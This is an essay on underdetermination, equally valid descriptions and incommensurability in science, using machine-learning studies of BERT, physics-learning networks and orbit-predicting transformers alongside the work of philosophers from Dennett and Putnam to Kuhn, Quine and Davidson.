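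Another reply is that each tie may end, but a new one will replace it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory's equivalent rival is an obstacle to believing it for as long as the rival exists, even if different rivals appear at different times. Those who argue this way cite Newton's theory, which has an equivalent version for each possible absolute velocity, to show how easily equivalents arise. If Kyle Stanford is right that absolute velocities do not belong in the theory, these versions are poor evidence that serious rivals will keep appearing. His own argument from history is stronger here because it does not need exact equivalents.

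There is no doubt that fitted models have many equally good rivals. New data may eliminate most of a large Rashomon set and still leave thousands of models. The important question is then whether the remaining models make the same predictions for the cases we care about.

### Equal test scores and unequal behaviour

In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that researchers could adapt to particular tasks with brief extra training, called fine-tuning. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs started from the same pretrained model and used the same examples, differing only in the random starting weights of the final layer and the random order of the examples. On the standard development set, which was similar to the training data, all 100 models scored between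 83.6% and 84.8%.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentences built to expose shortcuts. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", although the two sentences contain the same words. Accuracy on such examples ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, so even the best model was wrong about a third of the time. Models that were almost indistinguishable on the standard data therefore differed greatly in how they treated word order.

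Later work connected these failures to the models' weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts that one group of the 100 models used grammatical structure and did relatively well on sentences with overlapping words, while the rest treated a sentence almost as an unordered bag of words and failed badly. We can picture every possible setting of the weights as a place on a map, with the loss as its height. Two models lie in the same basin if a path joins them without crossing high ground. Juneja and colleagues found in 2022 that sorting the models by basin gave essentially the same split between those that used grammar and those that matched words.

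This is Laudan and Leplin's second argument applied to machine-learning models. Scores on ordinary sentences did not distinguish the models, but evidence about their weights did, and it also indicated which models would fail on unfamiliar sentences. However, all 100 models came from one pretrained network, so models from other networks may not divide as neatly.

McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss has many low points that are equally attractive to a learner with a weak inductive bias, meaning a weak preference for some of the models that fit its data over others. On that view, more consistent behaviour may require a stronger bias.

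Some differences between runs are due to chance and disappear with further testing. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning a smaller and a larger version of BERT 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task. On the test set, the error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points for the smaller version and 2.24 for the larger. Some of this spread arises because any limited test set happens to suit some runs better than others. On unlimited test data, the estimated standard deviations were only 0.21 points for the smaller version and 2.08 for the larger. By these figures, lasting differences accounted for about 7% of the variance in the smaller version's scores and 86% in the larger version's. Someone who chose the best 15% of the smaller version's runs on one set of sentences would have gained only 0.09 points on another set.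 The 66-point gap that McCoy and colleagues found is far too large for this explanation.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and 38 colleagues looked for the same problem in many kinds of system and named it underspecification. They trained several versions of each system on the same data, usually changing only the random starting weights, and checked that the versions had nearly the same test performance. They then gave the versions "stress tests", which measured behaviour that mattered in practice but did not affect the test score.

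D'Amour reports in a later comment on Breiman that the versions differed substantially more on the stress tests than on the ordinary test, sometimes ten times as much. The choice of random starting weights affected how well image classifiers worked on pixelated pictures and how sensitive language models were to gender. It also affected how medical imaging systems responded to different cameras, and how much predictions of patients' risks depended on their doctors' habits.

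Averaging the models, as Breiman had proposed, did not always solve the problem. An average sometimes did better on stress tests, but it could do worse than the best single version where the versions differed most. D'Amour compares this to averaging contradictory causal theories that all fit the data, which rarely gives the right answer. He recommends stating more precisely what a model must do, building knowledge of the subject into it and collecting better data. In Laudan and Leplin's terms, these remedies add auxiliary assumptions and widen the range of what researchers observe.

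BERT is old and small, and its mistakes tell us little about current models. But the two studies support a modest form of Laudan and Leplin's first argument, since models that had been tied performed differently once researchers tested them on new cases. Both studies depended on somebody thinking of the right case to try, so a tie can look permanent simply because nobody has yet thought of one.

### Networks that moved from one mechanics to another

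New evidence can also change which theory a network learns. Fu, Liu and Tegmark studied this in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?* (2025), using networks that predicted the acceleration of a moving object from its position x and velocity v. For each physical system, such as a pendulum, a network learned a single function S(x, v), much as a physicist would write down an energy. A final layer, shared by all the systems, predicted the acceleration as a weighted sum of 172 candidate terms built from S and its derivatives. A network's theory consisted of its functions and the weights learned for these terms.

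The candidates included what the networks needed to follow either Hamilton's or Lagrange's method. If T is kinetic energy and V is potential energy, the two methods give, for an object of mass 1 at ordinary speeds:

Hamiltonian: acceleration = −∂S/∂x, where S = T + V

Lagrangian: acceleration = (∂S/∂x − v × ∂²S/∂x∂v) / (∂²S/∂v²), where S = T − V

For a mass on a spring, in suitable units, the right answer is −x. One trained network used 42 terms to reach it, but most of those terms rose and fell together. When S contains nothing more complicated than squares and products of x and v, its second derivatives are constants, and multiplying x by any of them gives another multiple of x. Most of the terms were therefore in effect the same theory, repeated with different constants.

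Comparing 50 networks on each of four systems gave a similar result. The networks' individual weights differed greatly, but in 75% to 96% of the networks, depending on the system, one underlying pattern accounted for more than 80% of the variation in the terms. These patterns were strongly correlated between networks, so Fu and colleagues concluded that networks trained on the same system mostly agree.

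Next, they trained up to 1,000 networks, with different random starting weights, on a growing list of systems. The list began with the spring, followed by the pendulum, gravity, a relativistic spring (one moving near the speed of light) and two invented systems. Some networks failed when a new system was added, which suggests that their earlier success had come from a theory too narrow to extend. Others had failed on an easy system but recovered after training on harder ones. The average number of important terms fell as the list grew. In one network, the number of terms needed for the spring fell from 20 to 6.

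Fu and colleagues classified each network's theory by approximating its S as a multiple of T plus a multiple of V. They counted the theory as Hamiltonian if the two coefficients had the same sign, and as Lagrangian if the signs were opposite. When the networks were trained on only the spring or the pendulum, more than 90% of them learned Hamiltonian theories. From gravity onwards, they shifted towards Lagrangian theories.

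A second check measured how well the terms in successful networks could be recombined into the terms each method requires. The table gives the average R², where 1 is a perfect match.

| System | Lagrangian R² | Hamiltonian R² |
|---|---|---|
| Relativistic spring | 0.9999 | 0.9995 |
| First invented system | 0.9835 | 0.8205 |
| Second invented system | 0.9306 | 0.8734 |
| Double pendulum | 0.9712 | 0.7317 |

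The double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another, moves chaotically and has two angles instead of one. It also shows the widest gap between the two methods.

This is a weaker example of further evidence revealing the better theory than it might seem. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of coordinates prevented a Hamiltonian theory from reaching a low loss, and that the shift is therefore "not extremely surprising". For example, if the relativistic spring's mass and stiffness and the speed of light are all 1, the energy is 1/√(1 − v²) + ½x², and the true acceleration is −x(1 − v²)^(3/2). At 60% of the speed of light, this is −0.512x, but putting the energy into the Hamiltonian formula above gives −x, which is nearly twice as large.

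Hamilton's theory still correctly gives the rate at which momentum changes near the speed of light, but momentum is no longer proportional to velocity there, and the networks received only velocities. A physicist who knew the momentum could use either method. Whether the two are even different theories is disputed, so the networks' shift cannot show that Lagrange was right about the world and Hamilton wrong.

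The scores for the relativistic spring may be nearly equal because, in one dimension, a network can always get the right acceleration from the formula −∂S/∂x by using a suitable S. For this system, S = ½x²(1 − v²)^(3/2) works, although it is not the energy. With two angles there is generally no such S, so the double pendulum is better evidence that the networks had come to use something like Lagrange's method.

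Fu and colleagues propose letting the networks learn their own coordinates. The Hamiltonian theories might then remain viable, and the tie would return. Laudan and Leplin emphasised that new auxiliary assumptions can end a tie, but a missing assumption can also make one theory wrongly appear better.

The experiment was also limited in scope. Most results come from six simple systems that move in one dimension, and the networks differed mainly in their random starting weights. Training on the harder systems first led networks to rely on different terms. Fu and colleagues found no third description of mechanics, but they had chosen the 172 terms themselves, so a description that needed other terms could not have appeared.

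### Accurate orbits and a faulty law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested a network on planetary motion, where Newton's theory is beyond serious dispute for ordinary purposes. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets, which should be easy for a network that already used Newton's law.

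The network predicted the forces badly. When the researchers searched for a formula to describe its predictions, they found one that made no physical sense, and they got different formulas from different samples of solar systems. They concluded that the network had learned rules of thumb that worked for the original task rather than a general law of gravity.

The network's success with orbits is less puzzling given that Johannes Kepler described the shapes and timing of planetary orbits decades before Newton explained them by a force. Someone who knew only Kepler's laws could predict a planet's path well but would have no basis for calculating the force on it. On orbits alone, a theory with forces and one without them may do almost equally well. Newton's theory is better because it also covers falling objects and tides, and because the same law works in every solar system. The network's failure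 on forces is the same kind of evidence, because it comes from a task outside the original test.

### The same picture from differently organised networks

In the orbit experiment, a new task exposed the difference. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that agreed on their whole task. Each network drew one picture by calculating each pixel's colour from its coordinates. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people repeatedly chose images they liked and the program produced variations on them. The researchers then trained networks of the same design in the ordinary way to reproduce the same pictures.

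The outputs were almost identical, but the networks were organised differently. In the Picbreeder network that drew a skull, changing one weight could open and close the mouth, and changing another could make an eye wink. In the conventionally trained network, changing single weights mostly distorted the skull in ways that didn't match any recognisable part. Kumar and colleagues call the first kind of organisation unified and factored, and the second fractured and entangled.

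Comparing how the two networks respond to changes can favour one of them, even though comparing their finished pictures cannot. The Picbreeder network is better for an artist who wants related skulls, because small changes to it give sensible variations. For drawing only this one skull, neither is better. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models also contain fractured representations, and that these make it harder for the models to generalise, be creative and keep learning. Their evidence comes from small networks that drew a few pictures, so this remains a hypothesis. People's choices also guided the Picbreeder networks at every step, which may partly explain why the networks' parts look so natural to us.

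### When a difference is progress and when it is an error

If a model works differently from a human theory, the difference is an error when it leads the model to wrong answers where the theory gives right ones. The BERT models that ignored word order are a clear case, because anyone who knows English can check the answers. The orbit network's formulas for gravity were also wrong, since the researchers had simulated the planets and knew the true forces.

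A model's difference from a human theory is progress if the model succeeds where the theory fails and keeps succeeding in new conditions. A higher score on one test set is weak evidence of progress, since luck or shortcuts can produce it. The chess concepts that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero are a better candidate for progress, because the program kept beating strong opponents. If a model and a theory continue to agree on every case anyone can check, as the two skull networks do, the difference between them is neither progress nor error, though one may be easier to use.

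Researchers cannot decide which model is better by measuring how closely each resembles the accepted theory. Newton's law was a fair standard for the orbit network because the simulated planets obeyed it exactly. Real planets deviate from it slightly, so an astronomer in 1900 who judged networks by how closely they matched Newton's law would have rejected one that had learned the right law for Mercury.

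## The view that different descriptions can be equally valid

Some philosophers think that two descriptions can differ in more than notation, fit the evidence equally well, and both be right. They still require a description to succeed in describing or predicting something. But if several carvings (ways of dividing a subject into kinds and variables) succeed, they argue, nothing in the world makes one of them the single correct one.

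### Two patterns in the same dots

In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) asked whether beliefs are real or just a useful fiction for predicting what people will do. He started with a simpler case, a computer program that prints frames of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so the frame shows five black bars. The program then adds random noise. With 1% noise the bars are obvious, and with 50% they have disappeared.

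We could send someone a frame by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits (yes-or-no answers). Or we could send a rule, such as "ten black, ten white", and a list of the exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if nobody has found that description. With 50% noise, listing the exceptions takes as many bits as listing the dots, so the bars no longer count as a pattern.

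Dennett then imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple rule and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated rule that makes fewer. Both allow for their error rates when they accept odds, and both get rich. Brown can say that some of what Jones calls noise is really pattern. Jones can reply that the simple rule takes less work and leaves time for more bets.

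We can construct a case in which their descriptions are equally short. If a rule is wrong about a fraction p of n dots, listing the exceptions takes about n × H(p) bits, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Suppose Jones's rule takes 20 bits to state and is wrong about 10% of the dots, while Brown's takes 184 bits and is wrong about 5%. The totals for one frame are

Jones: 20 + 900 × 0.469 ≈ 442 bits

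Brown: 184 + 900 × 0.286 ≈ 442 bits

The two descriptions are equally long and less than half the length of the full list, so both patterns are real by Dennett's test. But the tie depends on the size of the frame, because a rule is stated only once while the list of exceptions grows with the number of dots. For 9,000 dots with the same error rates, Jones would need about 4,241 bits and Brown about 2,762. More data of the same kind would therefore favour Brown, though Jones might still prefer the simple rule because it is easier to use.

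Dennett's more difficult case concerns a woman called Ella. Jones and Brown each explain her behaviour by a different set of beliefs and desires, and their predictions usually agree. When they disagree, for instance about whether she will order steak or lobster, sometimes Jones is right and sometimes Brown is. If neither can find any regularity in these results that would improve their own account, Dennett sees no reason to call either account closer to the truth. He concludes that there could be "two different, but equally real, patterns".

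Suppose the two rules for the dots each take 184 bits and are each wrong on 5% of the dots, but never on the same dot. They agree on 810 of the 900 dots, and each is right on 45 of the other 90. More data will not break this tie, but someone who knew both rules would know which dots not to bet on. For one frame, stating both rules and listing the disputed dots takes 458 bits, slightly more than stating one rule and its exceptions. For 9,000 dots, it takes 1,268 bits, while one rule and its exceptions take 2,762. A critic of Dennett could say that the combination is the better description and that each rule captures only part of it. Dennett could accept this and still deny that either rule alone is the correct one.

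Donald Davidson compared rival accounts of a person's mind to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Dennett rejected the comparison because the two scales never give conflicting information about the weather, whereas Jones and Brown make different predictions about Ella. Their accounts are therefore not empirically equivalent, and are more like two models in a Rashomon set that have the same loss but make different mistakes.

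One objection is that Dennett's test is too generous, because there are endless ways to divide data into pattern and noise. Still, the test excludes some systems, such as astrology. Dennett points out that astrologers also find elaborate patterns in events, but nobody has got rich by betting on them.

### Counting objects and describing motion

Hilary Putnam argued that even the number of objects in the world depends on how we choose to describe it. He imagined a world of three individuals, x₁, x₂ and x₃. A philosopher whom Putnam names after Rudolf Carnap counts three objects. A "Polish logician" holds that any two or more things make up a further object, their sum, and so counts seven:

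x₁, x₂, x₃, x₁ + x₂, x₁ + x₃, x₂ + x₃, x₁ + x₂ + x₃

With n individuals, the logician would count 2ⁿ − 1 objects. Putnam held that the question of how many objects there really are has no answer until we decide how to use the word "object", and that the answer is straightforward once we have. He called this view conceptual relativity.

Raatikainen (2001), in *Putnam, languages and worlds*, objects that the argument confuses languages with theories. If Carnap and the logician use "object" in different senses, they are speaking slightly different languages and do not disagree. If they use it in the same sense, they hold conflicting theories and can't both be right.

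The two descriptions are also easy to translate into each other. Carnap can treat the logician's seven objects as the seven ways of choosing one or more of his three individuals, and the logician can treat those individuals as the objects that have no smaller parts. The descriptions would plausibly count as one theory in two notations under the test of Morita equivalence. Putnam accepted that such descriptions can convey the same information. He used them to argue against the idea of a single correct list of everything that exists, so his example does not show that two sciences could differ in content and both be right.

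Nelson Goodman went further, writing in *Notes on the Well-Made World* (1984) that "some truths conflict". His example was that the Earth stands still and that it revolves around the sun. The obvious reply is that it stands still relative to us and moves relative to the sun. Goodman thought this reply was only about two ways of describing motion, and that there is nothing left to say about how the Earth moves apart from any such description.

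Goodman called the descriptions "versions" and held that right versions make worlds. But in *Ways of Worldmaking* he also suggested that little depends on whether we speak of many worlds or of one world with many aspects. He described his position as "radical relativism under rigorous restraints" (de Donato-Rodríguez, 2009). Versions can be wrong, and adopting one does not make it right.

Critics such as Israel Scheffler questioned how people could make a world containing stars much older than people. Goodman (1993) replied in *On some worldly worries* that even new versions can make old worlds, and that this view has advantages over common sense. We can accept that there are several right versions without accepting that new versions can make old worlds.

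Philosophers called perspectivists hold that different descriptions can be equally valid. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science* explains Ronald Giere's comparison of scientific models to brain scans. A CAT scan uses X-rays to show the brain's structure, and a PET scan uses gamma rays to show its activity. Each leaves out what the other shows, and a doctor chooses between them depending on the question. Sandra Mitchell argues that scientists can often combine such partial models, as we combined the two rules for the dots.

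Some successful models are harder to combine. Margaret Morrison's example is the atomic nucleus, which physicists sometimes treat as a drop of liquid and sometimes as particles moving almost independently in shells. These models seem to contradict each other about what a nucleus is, so we cannot combine them as we would two scans of one brain.

### Whether some divisions are the world's own

David Lewis and Theodore Sider reject the idea that all successful ways of dividing up the world are equally good. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis observed that properties in the ordinary sense are abundant, since the members of any collection, however mixed, share at least the property of belonging to it. He argued that a small minority of properties are "natural". Things that share a natural property really resemble each other, and the basic laws of nature are about such properties.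 Mass and electric charge are likely examples, unlike artificial properties such as Goodman's "grue".

In *Writing the Book of the World* (2011), Sider imagines a universe full of fluid, red in one half and blue in the other. Its inhabitants ignore this boundary and divide the universe along a diagonal plane instead, with one word for everything on each side. Everything they say may be true, and we could translate it into our own terms. Sider thinks they would still be missing something because their words do not match the structure of their world.

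He extends this idea to logical words such as "there is". If one meaning of "there is" matches the world's structure best, then Putnam's question about the number of objects has an answer, even if people can use the words in other ways.

A realist may say that the world is dough that Carnap and the logician cut with different cookie cutters. Putnam replies by asking what the parts of the dough are, and any answer already uses one way of counting them. This shows that we can't describe the world without some set of concepts, but the world could still have a structure that some sets fit better than others.

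A more serious problem for Lewis and Sider is how anyone could discover which carving is the right one. Sider proposes to extend the familiar principle that we have reason to believe in the objects our best theories need. He thinks we should also believe that the basic concepts of those theories match the world's structure. For example, chemists classify elements by their number of protons rather than by the first letter of their names, because the number of protons explains how elements react.

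Goodman and Putnam could accept this example, since classifying elements by first letter predicts almost nothing. They disagree with Sider about cases where two sets of concepts are equally successful. In those cases, his principle supports both sets unless something besides success favours one. The principle did not even produce agreement about Putnam's small world. Lewis believed that any collection of things has a sum, so he would count seven objects, but Sider argued in 2013 that nothing has parts, which gives three. There may still be a right answer, but their method has not shown what it is.

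### Networks that arrived at other variables

In *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (2018), Iten, Metger and colleagues tested whether a network would arrive at the variables physicists use. Their network, SciNet, compresses observations into a few numbers and has to answer questions using only those numbers. In one experiment, it received simulated weekly observations of the sun and Mars from Copernicus's lifetime, given as angles seen from Earth. It had to predict the later angles, but could update its stored numbers only by adding a constant each week.

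SciNet stored two numbers that were linear combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the sun, although it was not given those angles. Copernicus had also put the sun at the centre, but much of SciNet's result came from a restriction that let it update the stored numbers only by adding a constant. The simulated orbits were circular, so Earth moved about 6.9° around the sun each week and Mars about 3.7°. Adding a constant would not work for the angle of Mars as seen from Earth, because Mars then changes speed and sometimes moves backwards.

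The restriction still allows many choices. The sum of the two sun-centred angles grows by about 10.6° a week and their difference by about 3.2°, so a network could store the sum and difference instead of the angles. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) repeated the test and again found linear combinations of the angles rather than the angles themselves.

Neither result gives us two rival accounts of the planets. If we know the sizes of the orbits, we can convert the Earth-centred angles into sun-centred ones and back. The direction of the sun from Earth is opposite to the direction of Earth from the sun. Earth's orbit lies inside that of Mars, so a line of sight from Earth crosses Mars's orbit at only one point. Each pair of angles therefore fixes the other. The motion is simpler in sun-centred angles, but an astronomer pointing a telescope uses Earth-centred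 ones. Iten and colleagues say that what makes a representation good is "a choice we have to make", not a property of the physical system.

The double pendulum seemed a better candidate for a real alternative. Physicists describe its state with four variables, the angle and angular velocity of each arm. Chen and colleagues studied it with the same method as the single pendulum. To estimate how many variables it needed, they measured how quickly the number of neighbouring states inside the trained network grew with distance. Doubling the distance increases the number about fourfold when there are two variables and sixteenfold when there are four.

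The program estimated the number of variables at 4.7, according to Columbia Engineering (2022). Chen and colleagues rounded such estimates to the nearest even number because they knew from mechanics that positions and velocities come in pairs, so they used four. Two of the four learned variables loosely matched the angles of the arms, but the researchers could not match the other two to any velocity, energy or combination they tried. When they restarted the program, it found the same number of variables but different ones. Columbia Engineering concluded that there are alternative ways to describe the universe.

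The experiment gives only weak support for that conclusion. Chen and colleagues also trained a small network to calculate the familiar quantities from the learned variables. Its errors were about 10° for each arm's angle, and 88° and 127° per second for the two angular velocities. The learned variables therefore contained much of the same information. If the errors arose because the small network translated badly, the two descriptions might be one theory in two notations. If they arose because the learned variables had lost information, the learned description was worse. We can't determine from the experiment how much of the error came from each source.

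Huang, Cho and Chen (2024), in *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos*, later made the learned variables easier to use by requiring them, during training, to change smoothly over time and spread out over the available space. Variables learned without these requirements jumped about. The requirements let the researchers use the variables to find resting positions and estimate how fast a pendulum swings.

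In *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics*, Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict its own compressed description of the next moment instead of the next image. From videos of a real single pendulum, it learned two variables whose plot closely matched that of angle and angular velocity, apart from a rotation and a reflection. In *Discovering Phase Space Structure in Learned Hamiltonian Systems*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built Hamilton's equations into a network and penalised it for using unnecessary coordinates. The number of coordinates the network used matched the number of independent ways each system could move.

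These results suggest that the strange variables of 2022 came more from the training method than from an alternative physics. But the later researchers also built in assumptions that hold for pendulums, which made familiar variables more likely. Networks trained differently may not produce a short list of variables. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) found that networks trained on video spread information about motion over many dimensions, and concluded that compact variables depend on the training data and objective.

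### What a machine and a human science would need

We should call a machine's description and a human science equally valid only if they fit the same evidence equally well and still differ after we translate between them.

Protein structure prediction does not meet the requirement of equal fit. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. According to the standard physical theory, most proteins settle into the shape with the lowest free energy, roughly the most stable one. But calculating that shape from physical principles is usually impractical for a typical chain of several hundred amino acids. In 2020, Google DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold 2 predicted many such shapes to within about the width of an atom in CASP, a contest whose organisers keep the correct structures secret.

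AlphaFold 2 and the physical theory do not predict equally well, because the theory makes no usable prediction for most of the protein shapes that AlphaFold 2 gets right. They also rely on different evidence. AlphaFold 2 learned from known structures and uses the sequences of related proteins, whereas a calculation from physics starts with the forces between atoms. The physical theory also covers questions outside the network's task, such as how a chain folds and what happens when we heat it. Huang and colleagues mention protein structure as a field where networks predict with remarkable accuracy, and add that methods for extracting insight from data have made much less progress. AlphaFold 2's success is a good reason to study what it has learned, but it does not show that its concepts and those of physics are equally valid.

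Two descriptions of planetary orbits come closer to being equally good. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to predict a planet's next position from different amounts of its past path. Linear formulas could recover the gravitational force almost perfectly from the activations of networks given only two positions (R² of about 0.999), and the shape and orientation of the planet's ellipse from those of networks given 100 (about 0.998). Liu and colleagues call the first kind of network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. The ellipse could be recovered less accurately from Newtonian networks, as could the force from Keplerian ones (both about 0.9).

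The Keplerian networks predicted better, because fitting a curve through many points reduces the effect of noise. So the networks did not fit equally well, and they had not received the same information. The two descriptions are also easy to translate into each other for a single planet orbiting a known sun. The planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse, and the ellipse and the planet's place on it determine the force. The differences between the descriptions matter more when another large body disturbs the orbit, because Newton's law still applies but a fixed ellipse does not.

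The requirement that a difference survive translation is hard to meet in cases like these, because we can in principle convert any complete description of a system's state into any other. Sider would say that one set of variables may still match the world's structure better, as red and blue do in his fluid universe. Goodman could reply that, once the translation is exact, the sets differ only in how useful they are for a given purpose.

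Incomplete descriptions are more promising. We cannot predict from Jones's rule where Brown's will fail, so we cannot translate one into the other. A weather network and a physics-based forecast could be related in the same way if they had the same average error but failed on different days. To find out, researchers would have to compare them day by day and look for anything that predicts which will be right. If the physics-based forecast did better on storms, for example, each method would be better for some weather. If researchers found no such regularity, even with much more data, the two forecasts would be a real example of what Dennett described.

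## The view that the rivals cannot be compared on common terms

Jones and Brown disagreed about the pattern but bet on the same dots. In 1962 Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who had turned to the history of science, and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued that scientists on either side of a major change of theory often have less in common than Jones and Brown did. They called the rival theories incommensurable, a word borrowed from mathematics, as Kuhn (1983) recalled in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*.

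In geometry, two lengths are commensurable if some unit fits a whole number of times into each. Lengths of 6 and 4 share the unit 2. The side and diagonal of a square have no common unit, because their ratio, √2, is not a fraction. We can still compare them, since the diagonal is longer and the ratio lies between 1.414 and 1.415. Kuhn likewise insisted that incommensurable theories can be compared. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, he had to repeat this often, because his early account seemed to make science irrational.

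### Standards and meanings

Scientists may not share a standard for judging theories. Followers of Aristotle and Descartes expected any theory of mechanics to explain how bodies attract each other, and objected that Newton's did not. Once physicists accepted Newton's theory, they stopped treating this as a scientific question, until general relativity answered it. Kuhn thought that scientists value accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, but that no rule fixes how much each should count. Two scientists who agree about every observation may therefore reasonably prefer different theories. Philosophers now call this lack of a shared standard methodological incommensurability.

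Feyerabend held that the theory we use to explain an observation determines what our report of it means. When an Aristotelian reports that a ball fell, the report means that the ball's impetus pushed it towards its natural place. When a Newtonian uses the same words, they mean that gravity pulled the ball towards the Earth's centre of mass. Feyerabend concluded that the predictions of two such theories can neither agree with nor contradict each other.

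Feyerabend nevertheless thought that experiments could favour one of the rival theories. His example was Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid. Einstein used the theory that heat is the motion of molecules to predict the statistics of this jiggling, and experiments confirmed his predictions. The older theory of heat, which did not involve molecules, could not explain the motion. On Feyerabend's account, the new theory won because of this difference, even though the two theories never contradicted each other.

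Feyerabend's view of meaning seems too strong. An Aristotelian and a Newtonian can agree, without a theory of falling, that a ball was at shoulder height and is now on the ground. Feyerabend could answer that this description becomes evidence for a theory only when someone derives it from that theory. But the derivation doesn't change where the ball is, which the Aristotelian and the Newtonian can both check.

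### Kinds that overlap

Kuhn's later version concerns classification and is more precise. It grew out of his attempts in the 1940s to read Aristotle's physics, parts of which looked like nonsense to him. They began to make sense when he realised that the word translated as "motion" also covered growth, decay and other kinds of change.

Kuhn's 1990 lecture *The Road Since Structure* limits incommensurability to words for kinds of thing, such as "dog", "gold" and "planet". Kuhn proposes that these words obey a no-overlap principle, under which two kinds may share members only if one contains the other. Every dog is a mammal, so those two kinds may overlap, but nothing can be both a dog and a cat. If we found an animal that seemed to be both, we would have to redraw that part of our classification instead of just adding a word for the animal. The duck-billed platypus forced naturalists to make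 such a change.

Astronomers faced this problem when Copernicus put the sun at the centre. The two systems contain these planets:

Ptolemy: Moon, Mercury, Venus, Sun, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn

Copernicus: Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn

Five bodies appear in both lists of planets, but the Sun and Moon appear only in Ptolemy's and the Earth only in Copernicus's. Neither kind contains the other, so by Kuhn's principle they cannot both belong to one classification. A follower of Ptolemy therefore could not express what Copernicus meant by "planets travel around the sun", since the Sun is itself a planet in Ptolemy's vocabulary.

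We cannot simply use two words, "P-planet" and "C-planet", because a word for a kind brings expectations with it. We expect a P-planet to circle the Earth and a C-planet to circle the sun, so anyone who used both words in earnest for Mars would have conflicting expectations about it. Kuhn allowed that we can keep a foreign kind in our vocabulary if we reserve it for a special purpose, as historians do when they speak of the seven "classical planets". A list of the seven bodies is not an adequate translation, because it does not tell us whether Ptolemy would have counted an eighth.

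Kuhn also used an everyday example from the linguist John Lyons. French has several words for floor coverings, including *tapis*, *paillasson* and *carpette*, but none matches the English "mat". A French speaker can describe any particular cat on any particular mat, but according to Kuhn no single French sentence is true in exactly the cases where "the cat sat on the mat" is true. This example is less convincing because a French speaker could join the words with "or", and nothing in French conflicts with the English word the way Copernicus's category of planets conflicts with Ptolemy's.

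People learn scientific terms in groups, which makes the terms harder to translate. Kuhn, in *Dubbing and Redubbing*, describes how students acquire the Newtonian words "force", "mass" and "weight" with almost no use of definitions. Students see a stretched spring, a hurled stone and a falling one, and hear a teacher apply the words to them. They learn "mass" together with the law that force equals mass times acceleration, so they learn what the word means and how the world behaves at the same time. Aristotelians counted the hurled stone as a forced motion and the falling stone as a free one, while Newtonians count both as forced. We can't correct an Aristotelian's use of "force" without also changing the words and laws connected with it.

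Some commentators see this later theory as a retreat from the sweeping claims of 1962. McDowell (2025) argues instead that the original claim was always about particular groups of terms, not whole languages, and that the later theory developed it.

### Why this is not underdetermination

Two theories can be tied on the evidence only if both account for the same evidence, so there must be a statement of that evidence that both sides understand. If Feyerabend were right about meaning, no such statement would exist for incommensurable theories, and they could be neither tied nor separated in the usual way.

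In Kuhn's later version of the view, two theories can fit their shared evidence equally well even if some terms of one cannot be translated into the other. Followers of Ptolemy and Copernicus meant different things by "planet", but both could record the angle between Mars and a particular star on a particular night without using the word. More evidence may break the tie without making the terms translatable. Astronomers abandoned Ptolemy's system long ago, but a modern reader still has to learn what he meant by "planet".

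Disagreement about standards is closer to underdetermination, and some philosophers call it "Kuhn-underdetermination". In such a disagreement, both sides can state the evidence, but neither the evidence nor their shared values determine which theory to choose.

### Too many translations, or none

Quine had raised a different problem about translation in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist who meets speakers of an unknown language and has no dictionary or interpreter. The speakers say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word may mean "rabbit", "attached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", because whenever one of these is present, so are the others. The linguist could point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai, but would first have to translate "same", and could do so in a way that fits any of the three readings.

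Quine concluded that many complete manuals for translating a language could fit everything its speakers are disposed to say and still conflict with one another. This is the indeterminacy of translation, which he thought went beyond the underdetermination of theories. When the evidence does not settle which of two theories in physics is correct, one of them may still be true, but Quine held that no further fact makes one of two such manuals right and the other wrong.

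Kuhn thought that Quine's arguments could also support the opposite conclusion, that often no exact translation exists. Each candidate translation keeps part of the original and loses another part, as in translations of poetry. In Kuhn's view, Quine had to give up the ordinary notion of meaning because he assumed that anything one language can express, another can too, an assumption Kuhn rejected in order to keep that notion.

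He did accept that people can understand any language with enough effort and imagination. Quine's linguist is really learning a language, and someone who succeeds becomes bilingual but may still be unable to translate. Bilinguals also have to remember whose classification they are using. Wang (2002) points out that they may understand the other side and still fail to communicate with it.

### Davidson's objection

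In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) argued that talk of radically different ways of conceiving the world makes no clear sense. He took languages to share a conceptual scheme if they can be translated into one another. A scheme wholly different from ours would then belong to speakers whose language we could not translate at all, and Davidson asked how we could recognise such a scheme.

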